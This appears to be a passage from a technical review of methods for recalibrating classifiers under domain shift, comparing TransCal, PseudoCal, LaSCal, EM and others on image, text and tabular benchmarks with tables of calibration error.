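Source labels improved calibration on average in every row, but much less than target labels did. In four of the 12 transfers between product types, source labels made calibration worse. All four were from reviews of electronics or kitchen appliances to reviews of books or DVDs. In the transfer from electronics to DVDs, for example, the ECE rose from 10.3% to 17.3%.

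TransCal estimates importance weights from the adapted features and chooses the temperature with the lowest weighted ECE on source data. It reduces large weights by raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, chosen to minimise the same weighted error. This choice is questionable because the power that gives the lowest estimated error may not give the most accurate estimate. TransCal still beat CPCS in all six rows that include both.

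For MCD on Office-Home, the remaining calibration problem looks larger when measured by ECE than by NLL. Recalibrating with source labels closed 44% of the ECE gap between no recalibration and recalibration with target labels, and TransCal closed 72%. On the same transfers, the two methods closed about 80% and about 93% of the NLL gap, respectively.

### Does adaptation make calibration worse?

Wang and colleagues also compared adapted models with a model trained only on the source. Across 12 Office-Home transfers, newer adaptation methods had higher target accuracy but higher ECE before recalibration. They found the same pattern on Office-31 and ImageNet-Sketch, and concluded that adaptation improves accuracy but worsens calibration.

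Pampari and Ermon showed that adapted models can be badly calibrated. They used CDAN, another relative of DANN, to adapt a small network from MNIST to USPS. The adapted network classified 70% of target digits correctly and had an ECE of 20.6%. They did not compare adapted and unadapted versions of a model, although their results are sometimes read as if they had.

Higher accuracy does not have to come with worse calibration. On Office-Home, Hu and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68.3% and an ECE of 11.8% for the adaptation method ATDOC. BNM, another method, was almost equally accurate at 68.7% but had an ECE of 26.8%. On DomainNet, ATDOC had an accuracy of 60.9% and an ECE of 8.2%, while BNM had an accuracy of 61.6% and an ECE of 24.3%. A likely reason is that BNM directly rewards confident predictions on target images, which raises confidence whether or not the predictions are right.

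The details of training seem to matter as much as the choice of method. Three of the studies used CDAN to adapt ResNet-50 to Office-Home. Averaged over the 12 transfers, the ECE before recalibration was 27.9% for Wang and colleagues, 14.6% for Hu and colleagues, and 10.3% for Pampari and Ermon. One possible cause is how long each group trained its models, since Hu and colleagues found that target NLL can overfit badly during adaptation.

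All of these image models are convolutional networks of a kind standard by 2020. The studies did not test vision-language models, which are trained on huge collections of captioned images. Such a model may have been trained on sketches and clip art before anyone adapts it, so the results for older networks may not apply to it.

### When weighting helps

Pampari and Ermon also tried importance weighting on the adapted Office-Home models, with both temperature scaling and Platt scaling. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to the model's outputs and has many more parameters than temperature scaling. These are the average ECEs over the 12 transfers.

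| Data used for recalibration | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 10.3 |
| Source labels | 13.4 | 9.6 |
| Source labels with estimated weights | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| Target labels | 6.3 | 3.6 |

Weighting fixed Platt scaling, which had made the models worse, but did not improve temperature scaling on average, where it improved six transfers and worsened the other six. It helped much more than average from MNIST to USPS, lowering the ECE after temperature scaling from 19.6% to 13.0%.

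Pampari and Ermon got better results when they knew the true weights. They took photographs of two kinds of object, mixed them 1:4 in the source and 4:1 in the target, and weighted the source photographs to match the target mix. With these weights, the ECE after temperature scaling fell from 12.4% to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% achieved with target labels.

They describe this as covariate shift, but changing only the mix of classes creates label shift, and their weights of 4 and 1/4 depend only on the class. The mistake did no harm because the two assumptions barely differ when the image nearly determines the label. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't help us choose between them.

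### Making up labels for the target

PseudoCal, proposed by Hu and colleagues, uses neither source data nor importance weights. It blends pairs of target images, with 65% of one and 35% of the other, and labels each blend with the class the model predicts for the dominant image. It then chooses the temperature that gives the lowest NLL on the blends. The idea is that images near the boundary between classes are more likely than images far from it both to be misclassified and to change predicted class when blended. The model's error rate should therefore be roughly the same on the blends as on real images.

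The table compares PseudoCal with other methods for three kinds of adapted model. MCC is an adaptation method that discourages confusion between classes.

| Data and adaptation | Accuracy | ECE, none | Source labels | TransCal | PseudoCal | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home, ATDOC | 68.3 | 11.8 | 7.7 | 14.7 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Office-Home, BNM | 68.7 | 26.8 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 11.1 | 2.2 |
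| Office-Home, MCC | 63.7 | 14.8 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| DomainNet, ATDOC | 60.9 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| DomainNet, BNM | 61.6 | 24.3 | 15.6 | 5.9 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| DomainNet, MCC | 56.7 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 22.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| VisDA, ATDOC | 76.0 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 0.5 |
| VisDA, BNM | 76.2 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 8.8 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| VisDA, MCC | 78.0 | 17.4 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

PseudoCal had the lowest ECE of the methods without target labels in eight of the nine rows. TransCal was much less reliable here than in the paper that introduced it. On DomainNet, it was the best method for BNM but nearly tripled the ECE for ATDOC.

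PseudoCal relies on classes forming separate clusters, and it can fail when labels are uncertain. Suppose a model gives every patient a 0.7 probability of malignancy, but only 62% of target patients have a malignant tumour. The model's best guess is "malignant" for every patient, so every blend of target samples gets that label. If the model also gives each blend a 0.7 probability of malignancy, its best guesses for the blends all count as correct. PseudoCal then lowers the temperature as far as it can, which pushes the predicted probabilities towards 1 and would raise the model's ECE on target patients from 8% towards 38%.

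Dong and colleagues compared PseudoCal with the training loss based on their expectation consistency condition. They trained networks on two of the three collections of digits and tested them on the third.

| Target and network | None | Source labels | TransCal | PseudoCal | Distributionally robust learning | Expectation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 26.9 | 9.1 | 22.3 | 8.5 |
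| USPS, LeNet-5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 8.9 | 15.5 | 8.1 |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 63.7 | 52.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| SVHN, DenseNet | 80.8 | 77.2 | 72.9 | 64.7 | 42.0 | 38.4 |

The new loss had the lowest ECE in eight of the nine combinations of target and network tested. Its lead over the runner-up was often small compared with the variation between runs. It changed accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

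Transfers to SVHN, the photographs of house numbers, are so hard that the networks have low accuracy as well as poor calibration. If a network is overconfident throughout, an ECE of 80.8% means that its accuracy is at most 19.2%, where random guessing would give about 10%. PseudoCal does badly here because most of the best guesses it uses as labels are wrong. Even if such a network were perfectly recalibrated, users would mainly learn not to rely on it.

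### Three problems that are equivalent in theory

Moreo compared calibrators designed for different assumptions, along with methods for estimating class proportions in unlabelled data and for predicting a classifier's accuracy on new data. Moreo proved that, for two classes, a perfect solution to calibration or either of the other two problems would also solve the remaining two.

At the regional hospital from earlier, a classifier calls all 216 large tumours malignant and all 784 small ones benign. Suppose 72 of the large tumours and 28 of the small ones are in fact malignant.

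- **From calibration:** the calibrated probabilities are 72/216 = 0.333 for large tumours and 28/784 = 0.036 for small ones. Adding them up over all patients gives 100 cancers. The classifier's expected number of correct answers is 216 × 0.333 + 784 × 0.964 = 828, an accuracy of 82.8%.
- **From class proportions:** a perfect estimator, applied separately to the large and small tumours, returns 33.3% and 3.6%. These are the calibrated probabilities.
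- **From accuracy:** a perfect predictor returns 33.3% for the tumours called malignant and 96.4% for those called benign. The numbers of malignant tumours are therefore 0.333 × 216 = 72 and 0.036 × 784 = 28.

The proof needs a solution that works for every subset of the data, so a single overall figure is not enough. If the hospital differed from the oncology centre only in its mix of tumour sizes, it would have 208 cancers instead of 100, but the classifier's accuracy would be almost the same, at 83.6%.

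The equivalence therefore does not make calibration easier. Practical methods for each of the three problems still need an assumption about the shift, and an assumption that holds for the whole population may not help with a subset. For example, Moreo turned estimators of class proportions into calibrators by fitting them to all the held-out source data, then applying them to target cases one score range at a time. Even under label shift, cases of a given class within one score range are distributed differently from that class in the full source data. This may be why the converted estimators did worse than most purpose-built calibrators under label shift.

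### Calibrators under covariate shift

For covariate shift, Moreo used three collections of reviews labeled positive or negative: film reviews by users (IMDb), short film reviews by critics (Rotten Tomatoes) and reviews of businesses (Yelp). Each collection was the source for each of the other two. The classifiers were three pretrained language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, with a new output layer trained on source reviews. Each of the 18 combinations of source, target and model had 100 test samples of 250 reviews, which ranged from only source reviews to only target reviews.

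None of the four calibrators designed for shifted data had a better average rank than Platt scaling with source labels. These included CPCS and TransCal, which assume covariate shift, and LaSCal, which assumes label shift. CPCS and TransCal did beat Platt scaling when the source was Yelp and the target was film reviews, the two domains whose topics differ most. LaSCal tended to do poorly there.

Two converted methods did best. One came from difference of confidences (DoC), which predicts a model's accuracy. The other came from PCC, which estimates the share of positive cases by averaging the model's probabilities. Used as a calibrator, PCC replaces the probabilities in each of five ranges with roughly their average, then applies some smoothing. This leaves most probabilities almost unchanged, so its success suggests that the original models needed little correction, but Moreo did not report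 results for uncorrected models.

The data also may not satisfy covariate shift. Long restaurant reviews and one-line film reviews have few texts in common, so their posteriors are hard to compare. The word "unpredictable" may be praise for a film's plot and a complaint about a restaurant's service. Moreo removed three-star Yelp reviews, the most ambiguous, which brings the labels closer to deterministic.

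The calibrators had only 250 unlabelled target reviews, which makes importance weights hard to estimate. A hospital with thousands of scans might get better results from CPCS or TransCal.

### Calibrators under label shift

For label shift, Moreo used ten two-class tabular datasets and four types of classifier. Moreo tested each combination on 100 samples of 250 cases, with the share of positive cases in each sample chosen at random between 0% and 100%. Because the cases within each class were also drawn at random, the label shift assumption held by construction.

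Unlike the usual ECE, the calibration error in these tests squares the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each of 15 bins. Moreo multiplied the result by 100, so a score of 1 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, and a score of 4 to a gap of 20.

The table shows scores averaged over the ten datasets for three types of classifier. The last column gives each method's average rank among 16 methods over all four classifier types. DMCal is a new method that Moreo based on an estimator of class proportions. It finds the mix of source classes whose scores best fit the target scores, then uses the share of positive cases in each range of scores as the calibrated probability.

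| Method | Assumption | Logistic regression | Nearest neighbours | Neural network | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | no shift | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| CPCS | covariate shift | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |
| TransCal | covariate shift | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 8.8 |
| LaSCal | label shift | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| EM | label shift | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| EM after source recalibration | label shift | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 5.5 |
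| DMCal | label shift | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.8 |

The best methods all assume label shift, and EM cut the error of Platt scaling by almost two-thirds or more. Their true calibration error may be even lower than their scores suggest, because chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model a positive score. Each bin in which the true probability is $p$ adds about $p(1-p)/250$. If all 15 bins contain predictions, the total is 0.01, or a score of 1.0. Differences between methods that score around 1 are therefore weak evidence of which is better calibrated.

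CPCS and TransCal rest on the wrong assumption here, but they still beat Platt scaling on average. This may be because the input often nearly determines the label, so the choice between the two assumptions matters less.

Two of the datasets fit this explanation. The task in Spambase is to predict whether an email is spam, and the words in the email are usually enough to tell. The task in cmc.3 is to predict women's choice of contraception, which facts such as age and education predict poorly. These are the scores with logistic regression.

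| Method | Spambase | cmc.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| CPCS | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| TransCal | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| LaSCal | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| EM | 0.7 | 2.1 |

The assumption makes almost no difference for spam. For contraception, however, EM's typical error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 27 for Platt scaling and 23 for CPCS. The contraception dataset, cmc.3, is also the smallest of the ten, so some of its larger errors may come from having less data.

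### When the right assumption is not enough

The fourth type of classifier, naive Bayes, is known for producing extreme probabilities. With it, EM's average score was 6.3 and LaSCal's was 2.5. On the yeast dataset, EM scored 35, which corresponds to a typical error of 59 percentage points. Label shift held there too, but EM also needs a classifier that is calibrated on the source.

Running LaSCal before EM did not solve this problem. With logistic regression on the dataset pageblocks.5, it raised EM's score from 1.0 to 23.8. Moreo suggests that LaSCal is unsuitable because it adjusts the probabilities to the target instead of the source. If so, using both methods corrects for the same change twice.

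When Moreo used DoC, the accuracy predictor, as a calibrator, it did well under covariate shift but was slightly worse than Platt scaling under label shift. DoC learns from simulated shifts how changes in a model's confidence relate to changes in its accuracy. For label shift, Moreo simulated samples with different class proportions, so the simulations matched the type of shift being tested. Someone with only unlabelled target data would not know which type to simulate.

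The harm from a wrong assumption was clearer when Moreo used calibrators to estimate class proportions. TransCal was the best method under covariate shift, but under label shift its estimates were typically off by about 20 percentage points, compared with an average of 25 for always answering 50%. The methods designed for label shift were the most accurate under label shift, but under covariate shift they tended to do worse than counting the classifier's positive predictions.
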